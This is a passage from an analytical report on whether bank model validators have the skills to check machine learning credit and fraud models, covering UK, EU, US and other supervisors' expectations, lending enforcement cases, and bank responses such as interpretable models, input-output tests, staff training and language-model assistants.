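Keeping separate inventories is reasonable, because fully validating a tool that summarises meetings would waste the time of validators, who are already scarce. Goodwin reports that the OCC found in May 2026 that banks were using generative and agentic AI mainly for productivity and customer service. Many of these tools would never have entered the model inventory, so a separate list may be the bank's first record of them. Many may also be trials, since only 29% of institutions were continuously operating and monitoring any AI system within a structured governance process.

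Banks can also apply proper controls to AI systems kept on a separate list. In ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, the model risk expert Kevin Oden says the new guidance gives banks "flexibility, not a pass". He advises them to consider a separate AI policy, with reports to the board and a process for assessing AI inside vendors' products.

On a less favourable reading, banks have taken their newest systems away from the staff they train to challenge models. An AI committee may include lawyers, technologists and business managers who have never had to design a test or calculate its sample size. Validators who never see a language model will not learn how to test one, so the competence gap would grow. The banking industry also did not need the exclusion in order to adopt AI. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the White House science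 office that the old model risk guidance remained an effective foundation even for AI, although the group wanted the agencies to clarify it.

The survey gives more support to the second reading, mainly because so few banks have replaced validation with tests better suited to generative AI. Only 10% of respondents measured how often it makes things up, 44% did not monitor or test individual AI uses at all, and another 31% did so only ad hoc. The lack of testing may do limited harm while most uses are minor, but the OCC has said that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions.

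A minor use can also become a major one without anybody changing the system's entry on the list. The alert-summary tool starts as a drafting aid, but if investigators get used to closing alerts after reading only the summary, the summaries in effect determine which customers the bank reports. A bank could guard against this by recording how staff use each system's output and sending the system to a validator when that use changes.

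## What have supervisors found, and what do they expect?

Bank supervisors can read validation reports, question validators and ask to see a model's code, so they are better placed than any survey firm to judge whether validators can do the job. Most of what they publish, however, is about banks' procedures. British and US supervisors have described faults in how banks manage machine learning models, but neither appears to have published a direct assessment of validators' skills. Their expectations of validators therefore rest mainly on what the work seems to require.

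### British banks' risk tiers, tests and monitoring

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reviewed how banks govern AI and machine learning models in 2025. It presented its thinking to 21 firms at two roundtables for chief risk officers on 20 and 22 October, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Bank of England slides cover risk tiers, testing and monitoring, as well as the warning about explainability tools.

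The PRA saw cases in which a bank's model inventory contradicted the bank's own policy. For example, the policy rated all AI and machine learning models as at least medium complexity, but the inventory listed them as low.

This looks like weak process, because anyone with a copy of the policy could sort the inventory and find the wrong entries in minutes, without knowing anything about machine learning. The mistake still matters to validators, because a low tier usually means a shorter and less frequent validation. SS1/23 also calls for an independent reassessment of each tier, so either nobody did one or the reviewer agreed that the model was simple, possibly through lack of skill. It is not clear from the slides which happened.

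Models that each belong in a low tier can also pose a larger risk to the bank when taken together. For example, a bank might use the same boosted-tree method for ten small loan books and rate every model low. If the method handles missing income data badly, all ten models go wrong at once. The PRA wants banks to consider such cases when they challenge their tiers, which takes judgement.

The comments on testing point more clearly to missing skill. The PRA warns that cross-validation and the usual performance measures assume independent cases and stable conditions, and that these assumptions often fail for machine learning. It also warns that banks frequently test models on clean data before using them in messier conditions. It prefers tests chosen for the data in question to routine ones.

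When a dataset has several records for the same borrower, a random split can put some in the training data and others in the test data, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. A validator who understands this would not accept the test as proof of accuracy, but might still use it because the bank's standard template requires it. An examiner could check whether the validator understands the problem by asking why the developers split the data as they did.

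Banks often said that how frequently they monitored a model depended on its tier, but most had no numerical limits in their policies. The PRA considers current monitoring too infrequent. Six months between checks, for example, may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself. If it recalibrates every week, the bank could use 26 versions in that time.

| PRA concern | Likely cause | Evidence that would help to settle it |
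|---|---|---|
| Inventory rates AI models below the policy minimum | Weak process | Whether anyone reassessed the tier, and their reasons |
| Tests assume independent, stable data | Missing skill, or a rigid template | The validator's explanation of the chosen test |
| Monitoring is too infrequent and has no numerical limits | Weak process or too few staff, with some missing skill | Who set the interval, and on what analysis |

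The slides do not cover validators' competence, so the causes in the middle column are inferred from the kind of fault. The slides also do not give the number of banks that had each problem.

The PRA suggests that banks decide before launching a model how much model risk they will accept, and that they set numerical triggers for validating the model again. It also advises them to track small changes. If a bank treats any change of more than 5% in the average predicted default rate as material, twelve monthly refits that each raise the rate by 2% would never trigger a review. Together, they would raise it by 27%, for example from 4% to about 5.1%.

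Because a model can deteriorate quickly, the PRA also suggests approving a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, having a way to switch off the original. It calls performance degradation "a consequence of poor model development testing". That is too strong, because a bank that had tested better in 2019 would still not have known how mortgage payment deferrals would affect recorded defaults in 2020.

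### What the ECB asks of validators

The European Central Bank is more explicit about what validators should know. Its guide to internal models covers the models that banks use to calculate capital requirements. The ECB (2025) published a revised version on 28 July 2025, with a new section on machine learning. The ECB says in its questions and answers on the guide that the industry had asked for clarification.

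Supervisors expect senior managers and people in all three "lines of defence" (developers and users, risk functions such as validation, and internal audit) to have sufficient knowledge of machine learning, according to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. A further update in June 2026 left these expectations in place.

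Validators must question whether a model's complexity is justified, how stable its results are, how the developers chose its settings and how much the results depend on randomness in training. They must test it on cases held back from training and on data from later periods. Banks should use explainability tools to look for instability and poor performance, and assess those tools at least once a year.

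Developers have to record the random seeds and the order of the data so that a validator can rebuild the model and then refit it with other seeds. The validator's harder task is to decide whether a small gain in accuracy justifies a more complex model, as with the gain from using boosted trees instead of logistic regression in the LendingClub comparison described earlier.

The ECB can enforce these expectations because banks need its permission for material changes to their capital models. An inspector who doubts a validation can raise the problem before the bank uses the new model. Under the guide, a bank also remains fully responsible for work it outsources and must retain knowledge in-house. Hiring a consultant to validate a neural network would therefore not be enough if nobody at the bank understood the result.

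However, the guide does not cover fraud or money-laundering models, or lending models that are not used to calculate capital. In the ECB's 2025 workshops, banks reported using neural networks mainly for fraud detection. The most detailed European expectations for validators therefore do not apply to the models that validators would probably find hardest to check.

In 2020, Dupont and colleagues at the French banking supervisor proposed four levels of explanation, ranging from observing an algorithm's behaviour to replicating it. The appropriate level would depend on the audience and the risk. A customer might need a short justification, while an auditor of a high-risk model might need to rebuild it. They also suggested that supervisors could use their own datasets and challenger models to test banks' models, which would require supervisors to have technical staff too.

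The European Banking Authority's November 2021 discussion paper on capital models recommended that developers, validators and the unit that controls credit risk all have appropriate knowledge of a machine learning model, and that banks avoid unnecessary complexity. The consultancy submission quoted earlier replied to this paper. In August 2023 the Authority published a follow-up report that summarised the responses and examined how data protection law and the EU's AI Act would affect the models. The 2025 guide made similar ideas part of the ECB's own supervision.

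### Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect in May 2027 and covers all kinds of models, including AI, at federally regulated banks and insurers. It says these institutions should resource model governance properly and have people with suitable skills.

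The Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed AI model risk management at selected banks in 2024. It reported that banks generally required independent validation for higher-risk AI, while colleagues who had not worked on the system could review lower-risk uses. This saves validators' time but relies on accurate risk ratings, and the PRA and the OCC have both found ratings that looked too low. In November 2025 the Authority proposed guidelines under which institutions should have adequate capabilities and capacity for the AI they use.

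The Hong Kong Monetary Authority issued twelve high-level principles on AI in 2019. One calls for sufficient expertise and another for rigorous validation.

| Document | Models covered | Skills expected |
|---|---|---|
| UK: SS1/23 | All models at banks with permission to use internal capital models | Technical expertise, with the skills for each role documented |
| Euro area: ECB guide | Capital models | "Sufficient" knowledge of machine learning |
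| United States: SR 26-2 | Complex quantitative models, but not generative or agentic AI | "Appropriate" expertise |
| Canada: E-23 | All models, from May 2027 | Proper resourcing and suitable skills |
| Singapore: 2025 proposal | AI | Adequate capabilities and capacity |
| Hong Kong: 2019 principles | AI | Sufficient expertise |

None of these documents defines how much knowledge is enough, so a bank could claim to meet any of them when its only evidence is that its validators took a two-day course. A fixed qualification might become outdated quickly, but a supervisor who wanted a firmer standard could ask validators for a practical demonstration, such as finding data leakage planted in a copy of one of the bank's own models.

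### US guidance without supervisory criticism

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published some of the best public evidence on AI models at US banks. It reported in May 2025 that the OCC had reviewed seven large banks' use of AI between 2019 and 2023. The OCC found that many of them had satisfactory risk management for their AI and machine learning models. It made several recommendations but issued no "matters requiring attention", which are formal findings that a bank must correct.

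The OCC found that some of the banks rated their AI models as low risk, much as the PRA later found in Britain. Some risk assessments left out factors specific to AI, and all seven banks provided limited information on how they tested for bias. The results were still generally good, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of validation, at least at the largest banks, which also have the largest validation teams. But the GAO does not report whether the OCC assessed the validators themselves.

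In April 2026, SR 26-2 limited what examiners can do about a validation team that lacks expertise. Suppose a bank uses boosted trees to approve loans, but nobody on its validation team has ever worked with them. An examiner could previously have told the bank that the team fell short of SR 11-7's call for competence. SR 26-2 still describes effective challenge as work for experts, but the OCC states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". To criticise the bank formally, the examiner now has to show that its lack of skill creates a problem under some other standard.

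The legal change is smaller than it looks. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was never formally binding, but its references to supervisory expectations left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure from it. Since 2021, the agencies' regulations have also said that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to comply with guidance. SR 26-2 includes that statement in its own text and gives examiners fewer specific practices to cite. SR 11-7 was detailed enough to suggest linking validators' pay to the quality of their work.

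A footnote in SR 26-2 confirms that examiners can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. According to Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus*, a 2026 rule also lets examiners issue a matter requiring attention before a problem reaches the threshold for an unsafe practice. But a competence gap is hard to fit into either category, and harder to establish than a missed annual review was, because the examiner has to argue that harm could follow from faults that nobody has found.

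The new guidance is also aimed at fewer banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may apply to smaller banks with many complex models. A bank with $10 billion in assets and a fraud model from one vendor may reasonably conclude that the guidance is not meant for it.

The agencies say they revised the guidance in response to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They argue that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may now be enough to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. This could give scarce validators more time for the models used to approve loans.

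Federal Reserve Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman has made a similar case for AI in general, arguing that low-risk uses should be regulated more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that the OCC's November framework likewise tells examiners not to treat AI as a unique risk.

Pressure from examiners can also lead banks to produce paperwork instead of building skill. U.S. Bank responded to the OCC's criticism with validation reports that a colleague signed after only reading them. A bank that mainly fears criticism for late reviews has a reason to hire people who finish reports on time, whether or not they can find a leak.

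Critics worry about what will make banks invest in validation now. A head of validation who wants to hire a machine learning specialist for $250,000 a year could use an examiner's criticism as a strong argument at the budget meeting. Without it, they would have to persuade managers on other grounds. Small banks came under regulatory pressure later than large banks and also began investing in validation later, which gives some support to this concern.

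The American Banker opinion article quoted earlier accepts that the old guidance fitted language models badly, but objects to removing it without a replacement. It also notes that the GAO found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and concludes from this that the guidance carried "full supervisory expectation". That reads too much into the finding, which concerned whether the agencies should have submitted the guidance to Congress.

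The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator says these limits could obstruct oversight as AI increases the risks to banks.

Formal criticism over AI was already rare. The GAO counted 17 AI-related matters requiring attention that the OCC had issued since fiscal year 2020, or about three a year among roughly a thousand banks. The GAO does not say how many concerned validation. The low count does not prove that the change is harmless, because the possibility of criticism may have influenced banks that never received any.

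The most detailed surveys of validation staff predate April 2026, so there is no good evidence yet on how banks have responded. The new approach probably helps banks that already have skilled validators, because those banks can make better use of them. But it removes one of the stronger arguments for hiring skilled validators at banks that have none.

### Can examiners judge a validator?

An examiner who assesses a validation faces much the same difficulty as the validator did, because the work is technical and the people who did it know the model better. The examiner usually has less time, too. The GAO found that US financial regulators had trained staff in AI, hired people with relevant knowledge and set up working groups. It did not measure whether examiners had become better at finding faults, and banks' claims about their own validators lack the same kind of evidence.

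Representatives of three private-sector organisations told the GAO that inexperienced examiners might burden firms with unnecessary examinations or findings. Such examiners might just as easily accept a weak validation, but banks have little reason to complain about that.

The GAO identified the clearest weakness at the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions. The NCUA's guidance on model risk dated from October 2016 and covered only interest rate models, although credit unions were by then using models for lending and fraud detection. The NCUA also had no authority to examine the vendors that supply most of credit unions' AI. Its examiners could borrow from the banking agencies' guidance, which the GAO praised for its detail on validators' expertise, independence and authority. Less than a year later, the banking agencies replaced that guidance with the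 shorter SR 26-2. The NCUA generally agreed with the GAO's recommendation to improve its own guidance.

The Bank of England simulation and the French study show that some supervisors have technical staff. But a few specialists at headquarters cannot attend every examination, and their published work is little evidence of the average examiner's technical skill.

US state regulators have tried to help ordinary examiners with a playbook for inspecting AI. Their national organisation, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released it on 16 September 2026, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the playbook sets out questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) points out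 that the playbook, unlike SR 26-2, covers generative AI.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, though the OCC supervises the largest, which have national charters. Most state-chartered banks are well below the $30 billion threshold, so the playbook may affect them more than the federal guidance does.

Examiners can check a bank's claim that it uses no AI. They may ask for its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent system changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). A vendor may have added AI in a routine update, or staff may be using tools the bank has not approved. An examiner with no training in machine learning can find such cases by comparing these records.

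An examiner can confirm that the bank has a report on its loan model and that the report covers data, testing and monitoring. Judging the quality of the validation is harder. To notice that the validator never asked when the collections desk makes its calls, the examiner needs some of the knowledge the validator lacked. A standard list of questions could help if it includes requests for evidence that is hard to produce without understanding, such as a serious fault the validation team found and how they found it.

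In August 2024 the state regulators set up an AI advisory group to get some of this knowledge from outside. The CSBS list of members includes the heads of technology firms, a consumer advocate and a fair-lending specialist. Some members run companies that sell AI tools or analysis to lenders, so the regulators have to weigh those members' commercial interests as well as their expertise.

Harker (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Without reading code, they can ask who owns a model, how it was tested and what limits apply to its use. But checking a bank's controls will not by itself reveal whether a validation that looks skilled has missed a fault.

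Supervisors also have to decide which AI risks deserve their specialists' time. In June 2026 US regulators were discussing AI in every bank examination but were not yet being prescriptive, according to The Daily Record (2026). By October they were asking whether banks used Chinese technology, used AI agents in cyber defence and could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Examiners who spend time on these serious risks have less time for older models, such as a boosted-tree loan model that has been in use for three years.

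### The Apple Card and other lending cases

The best-known investigation of a US credit algorithm did not find unlawful discrimination. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple Card had offered him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they shared their finances. Others reported similar differences, and the New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card.

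In March 2021, the department reported that it had found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact in data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally received similar results. Spouses who share a bank account can still have different credit histories, which explained many of the complaints. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

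The case shows neither that weak validation harmed anyone nor that the validation was good. The department looked for discrimination in the outcomes, so its report is not evidence of whether the bank's validators could have found a leak or an unstable interaction. US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's sex on a credit card application, so anyone testing for this kind of bias has to infer sex from first names or similar information. A validator needs to know how errors in that inference could hide a real difference.

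A Massachusetts settlement is a closer example of a validation failure. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced that Earnest Operations, a student lender, would pay $2.5 million. According to the attorney general, the company had not tested its underwriting model for disparate impact. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The company also agreed to improve its governance and testing of such models.

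A competent validator should question the alleged fault, because an applicant's college may help to predict default but can also stand in for race. However, the case was settled, so no court tested the allegations, and Earnest is not a bank. The public allegations also concern a missing test, and do not show whether the company employed anyone who knew how to run it.

Federal pressure to look for disparate impact has weakened. In May 2025, the GAO reported that the OCC planned to keep assessing how banks managed bias in AI models. Two months later, following an executive order, the OCC told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact. A validator may still want to test for it, because state law or a later administration may require it.

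The GAO's other examples show harm or weak controls, but not a lack of skill among validators. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the OCC fined Bank of America a total of $225 million over its handling of prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits. The bank had used an automated fraud filter to freeze accounts unlawfully. The GAO counts the case as AI-related, but the bureau described the filter as a simple set of flags, so it was probably not a machine learning model.

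The National Credit Union Administration also wrote to a credit union about insufficient governance, reporting and risk mitigation for an AI program that approved loans instantly without steps such as verifying income. Noticing the missing income check did not require understanding the algorithm.

None of these cases publicly establishes that customers suffered because a validator lacked the skill to find a fault in a machine learning model. The Massachusetts allegations come closest. The absence of an established case is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because an investigator would have to find the fault, show that it was visible at the time of the validation, and work out why the validator missed it. A regulator can usually prove a violation of the law without the last step.

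### Confidential findings

Much of the relevant evidence is probably in examination files that the public cannot read. US rules treat examination findings as confidential and generally forbid banks to disclose them without their regulator's permission. The GAO could count the OCC's 17 AI-related findings because it audits the agency, but its report does not identify the banks or the problems found. The British slides include no bank names or numbers.

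Confidentiality may encourage banks to speak more openly to examiners, and publishing a weakness in a fraud model could help criminals exploit it. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a supervisor found no skill problems or never looked for them. It can also hide successes, such as a validator stopping a faulty model before launch.

Supervisors already decide what a bank has to fix, so they could also record whether each validation failure came mainly from a lack of knowledge, staff, access or authority, and publish the totals once a year without naming any bank. The OCC makes only about three AI-related findings a year, so it would have to combine several years or include less formal observations to protect the banks' identities. The totals would still depend on examiners' ability to recognise a lack of knowledge.

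## What have banks done to close the gap, and has it worked?

Supervisors ask banks for enough expertise but don't specify how much, so banks have largely worked out their own responses. They can change the models they build, the tests their validators run, the people who run those tests, or the uses they allow for a model. Some of these changes make validators more competent, while others reduce the skill a validation takes or limit the losses when a validator misses a fault.

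A bank can respond to the gap by choosing a model its validators can understand. Researchers have measured the resulting loss of accuracy fairly well, and it is usually small. But no bank appears to have published figures showing that this or any other response led its validators to find more faults.

### Models that are easier to read

A monotonic constraint forces a model's prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. For missed payments, the rule is:

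F(x) ≤ F(x′) whenever x′ has more missed payments than x and is otherwise identical

As the software builds each tree, it rejects any split on missed payments that would assign a lower risk to the side with more of them. It also limits the values in later leaves so that they cannot reverse this order. No applicant's predicted risk can then fall after a missed payment, so the validator of the loan model does not have to search several hundred trees for such cases.

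*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much accuracy boosted trees lose under monotonicity constraints. Koklev trained the trees with and without the constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries and the same data splits each time. The losses below are averages over the three libraries, as a percentage of the AUC.

| Dataset | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC |
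|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| German credit | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

For a lender with hundreds of thousands of past loans, a loss of 0.1% or 0.2% hardly matters. The German result is close to meaningless, because the test set had only 300 borrowers. In the Polish data, a measure of the error in the predicted probabilities worsened by about 13%, which anyone looking only at the AUC would miss. That would matter to a bank that uses those probabilities to set interest rates.

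The direction of a constraint can also be right for some borrowers and wrong for others. In the invented portfolio from earlier, new accounts raised the default rate for people with long credit histories but lowered it, from 12% to 6%, for those with short ones. If the developers don't let predicted risk fall with new accounts, the model can do no better than predict 9% for everyone with a short history, and the AUC drops from 0.62 to 0.58. The constraint removes an error if the reversal was an accident of one year's lending, but adds one if the reversal was real.

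Constraints therefore reduce how much a validator needs to know about decision trees, but the validator still has to understand borrowers. They don't help with the collections-desk variable in the loan model, because more calls go with more risk, and anyone setting the constraint would have chosen that direction.

A generalised additive model goes further and limits the whole formula to curves for single inputs and, in many versions, surfaces for pairs:

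ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here f_j is the curve for input j, and f_jk is the surface for inputs j and k together. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), it comes from Microsoft Research and gives exact explanations of individual predictions. The algorithm fits a very small tree to one input, moves on to the next, and goes round many times. It then adds up all the trees for each input to make one curve. An invented applicant's score might look like this:

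| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.9 |
| Income of £24,000 | +0.2 |
| One missed payment | +0.7 |
| 85% of card limit used | +0.5 |
| Several new accounts and a short history | −0.3 |
| Total | −1.8 |

The starting value corresponds to a default risk of 5.2% and the total to 14.2%. The model adds these contributions to produce its prediction, so the validator does not need SHAP or LIME to estimate them. Correlated inputs can still cause confusion, because the algorithm may divide a shared effect between two curves almost arbitrarily.

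Most of the recent evidence on the accuracy of these models comes from outside lending. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that the explainable boosting machine ranked ahead of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on regression datasets. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and concluded that the loss of accuracy is modest for many uses with tabular data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) found that an additive model with interactions had an advantage over boosted trees on data unlike its training data. If this also holds for credit, the advantage would help in recessions and with applicants whom the bank used to refuse.

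In credit, an additive model can lose at most roughly the difference in performance between boosted trees and a scorecard. That difference was only 0.015 of AUC in the LendingClub comparison described earlier, but it can be wider. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles (models that combine many smaller ones) gained 0.03 to 0.05. The same paper describes hybrid models, which keep a readable scorecard and add a more complex component. A validator can see how far that component moves each applicant's score and concentrate on the people it moves most.

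Some of this work comes from banks. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), from the corporate model risk department of Wells Fargo, a large US bank, presents a new additive model and compares it with the explainable boosting machine. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023), also from Wells Fargo, builds additive models from XGBoost because monotonic constraints are hard to add to an explainable boosting machine. A lender would want such constraints to stop the predicted risk from rising as a borrower's credit history gets longer. A model risk department that can invent such methods clearly has skilled people, but few banks are as large as Wells Fargo.

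Readable models don't make validators check more carefully. Six of the eleven data scientists in the first planted-fault study had an additive model, which shows a curve for every input, yet the eleven together still missed three-quarters of the faults. The validator of an additive loan model would see a steep curve for collections calls, but would still have to ask when the desk makes them.

### Tests that need no inside view

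Banks can also give validators tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. PiML, a free toolkit, includes many of them. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states that several financial institutions have adopted the toolkit since its launch in May 2022. PiML can train interpretable models, but its diagnostic tests work on any model, and later versions need only a file of predictions. A bank could therefore test a vendor's model without seeing its code.

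| Test | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger model | Needless complexity, unstable predictions | Anything wrong with data that both models share |
| Grouped explanation | Heavy reliance on an odd type of information | A bad input inside a sensible group |
| Structured what-if test | Wrong directions, sudden jumps | Effects nobody thought to try |
| Search for weak segments | Bad predictions for a small group | Groups that the data do not identify |
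| Shifted data | Fragile predictions, inputs that change after launch | Shifts unlike those tested |

A challenger is easy to build with modern software. An older Risk.net article, *Banks tout machine learning amid regulatory concerns*, describes banks using machine learning to build challengers and cutting the time they spent on validation. But two models with the same leak will agree. A more revealing challenger uses only facts that the validator can confirm the bank knew on the day of the application. If the main model's AUC is 0.90 and this challenger's is 0.66, the validator has good reason to ask where the difference comes from, even without examining the main model's trees.

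Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated inputs into groups, such as credit behaviour, stability and socioeconomic status, and reporting one importance figure for each group. In the earlier example of two identical inputs, SHAP gave (2, 0) for one model and (1, 1) for the other. The group total is 2 in both cases, so grouping removes an arbitrary difference. But if one of those inputs stands in for ethnicity, the group figure doesn't show which of them the model uses. Cickovic and Serafino also warn that defining sensible groups can become a research task when a model has many correlated inputs. It is harder still when developers generate hundreds of inputs automatically.

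In a structured what-if test, the validator changes related inputs together. For example, a validator who raises a five-year loan at 8% from £10,000 to £15,000 should also raise the monthly repayment from £203 to £304 and increase the applicant's debt-to-income ratio to match. This avoids the impossible combinations that distort SHAP. The apartment experiments suggest that it is a good habit to write down the expected result before running the test.

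Software that searches for weak segments splits the data by one or two inputs at a time and looks for large errors. It might find 600 young self-employed borrowers for whom the model predicted 36 defaults and 66 occurred. It can also raise many false alarms. With eighty inputs, each split into five bands, pairs of inputs alone produce 79,000 segments. If each has a 5% chance of looking bad by chance, the search will flag nearly 4,000 segments in a sound model. The validator has to know this and confirm any finding on loans the search did not use.

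Tests on shifted data show how a model behaves when conditions change. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025), written by staff at the US card company Discover Financial Services, reports such a test on a public file of 32,581 loans. Giving the numerical inputs random new values cut the model's accuracy from 93.4% to 79.1%. That is only slightly better than always choosing the larger of the two classes, which held 78.2% of the loans. Random values are also a poor imitation of a recession, in which incomes fall and debts rise together.

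The simplest shift test compares the inputs in the development data with the inputs for new applications. The collections-calls column, full of nonzero numbers in the development data, would be zero for every first-time applicant, which a junior analyst could find with a spreadsheet.

All these tests reduce how much machine learning a validator has to know, and they probably give the best return for a bank with a weak team. Validators still need judgement about lending to choose a realistic scenario or decide whether a weak segment matters.

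### Specialists, training and earlier involvement

Hiring, training and job rotation are the only responses that aim directly at competence, and they are the least documented. McKinsey reports that a quarter of European banks already had dedicated validation teams for generative and agentic AI, and another 14% were setting them up. Only 4% had built dedicated tools for the work.

The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) gathered heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies in October 2025. They said headcount had risen significantly as they brought more models under SS1/23. Much of the extra work was documenting and managing those models, so the new staff did not necessarily bring machine learning skills. The participants also said that many AI teams and vendors came from outside banking and did not know how banks control their models. They added that it was unclear whether developers,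 model risk staff or specialist validators should do the testing.

Gnutti (2025), who heads internal validation at Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, gives a franker account than most in *AI Growth Forces Banks to Reinvent Model Validation and Governance*. The bank's models rose from under 300 in 2020 to nearly 700, and the coverage of independent validation fell below 70%. The bank responded with a new way of scoring model risk, a central inventory of AI systems, more automation, and a framework for machine learning credit models. Under the framework, validators check for overfitting, interpretability and how sensitive the model is to its settings.

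Such a framework lets one specialist guide many colleagues. It requires a validator from a scorecard background to ask about tree depth, which they would not otherwise have thought to do. But the framework can also turn into the kind of routine testing that the Prudential Regulation Authority criticised.

Retraining suits validators who already know the bank's products. Dorothee Ancira, head of internal validation at Santander UK, argues for continual retraining in *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a sponsored article about a Risk.net event. The bank does not give results. In the submission on capital models quoted earlier, the consultancy was sceptical about training alone and wanted a senior expert to supervise the first validations. That seems right, because people learn this subject mostly from faults they have seen.

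A bank could also move developers into validation for a year or two. Someone who has tuned many boosted-tree models knows how easily test data leak into the choice of settings. The bank would have to stop them from validating models they built, and perhaps those of close colleagues. Someone who expects to return to the lending team also has a reason to go easy on its models. A permanent move would avoid this, but many developers may not want one.

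Earlier involvement changes when validators apply the skill they have. *From gatekeeper to coach* describes a model risk manager who asked an awkward question about the reasons for refusals after a large bank had moved its credit decisions onto opaque models. The question would have taken little work to answer at the design stage. A validator who is involved early can also insist that the bank save every input as it stood on the application date, because no later review can recreate those records.

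Advising developers early makes a validator less independent. If the validator recommends an additive model with forty pairs of inputs and the developers spend six months building it, the validator will be judging their own advice at the formal review. A finding that the design was wrong would embarrass them as well as the developers. A bank can record the advice and have a second validator do the final review. But a team of two or three may have nobody left to do that review, so separating advice from approval is hardest for the small banks that most need early advice.

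### Validation software and language-model assistants

Ordinary validation software collects documents, runs a standard set of tests and fills in a report template. Ancira describes automated pipelines at Santander UK that produce a first draft of the report, setting out the data to examine and the tests to run. This leaves validators more time to challenge assumptions.

Most of the published figures on savings come from McKinsey, which sells this kind of work. In its survey article, McKinsey estimates that validation time could fall by 30% to 50%. At the Risk.net event, a McKinsey associate partner said many banks using traditional automation reported 20% to 30% faster turnaround. If each validation took a quarter less staff time, the same team could do a third more of them. With the number of validations growing by 10% a year, that gain would last about three years. Faster validation relieves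 the shortage of people, but nobody in these accounts measured whether validators used the time saved to find more faults.

Language-model assistants can handle work that is less standardised. Intesa Sanpaolo uses generative AI to convert code, help with testing and draft reports. The AI is restricted to a closed set of documents and used with human oversight. Code conversion could be particularly useful to a validator who knows an older statistical package but reads Python slowly.

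The best figures on how well an assistant finds method errors concern scientific code, which resembles bank model code in many ways. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that checks Python programs for 66 kinds of mistake. The tool was 97.7% accurate on its own test files. On code from 38 published papers, a stronger language model judged only 62% of the tool's warnings correct, and on a second set of papers, 54%.

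The tool's record on leakage was mixed. On notebooks that people had labelled, it caught every case where the developer had calculated averages or ranges from the test data before training, though about a third of those warnings were false. It caught only 18% of cases where the same test data was used repeatedly, and none where the same records appeared in both training and test sets. Of its 21 most serious warnings on the first set of papers, 5 were right. The tool runs a small model on a single graphics card, so the leading models of 2026 would probably do better. But no model, however good, could learn from the code alone that bank staff overwrite a field after a default.

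Okpala and colleagues gave a team of agents a larger share of a validator's job, including rebuilding the model, judging its conceptual soundness and analysing its results. They checked the agents' output by hand and found it accurate, but they did not plant faults, so they could not measure what share of faults the agents would catch.

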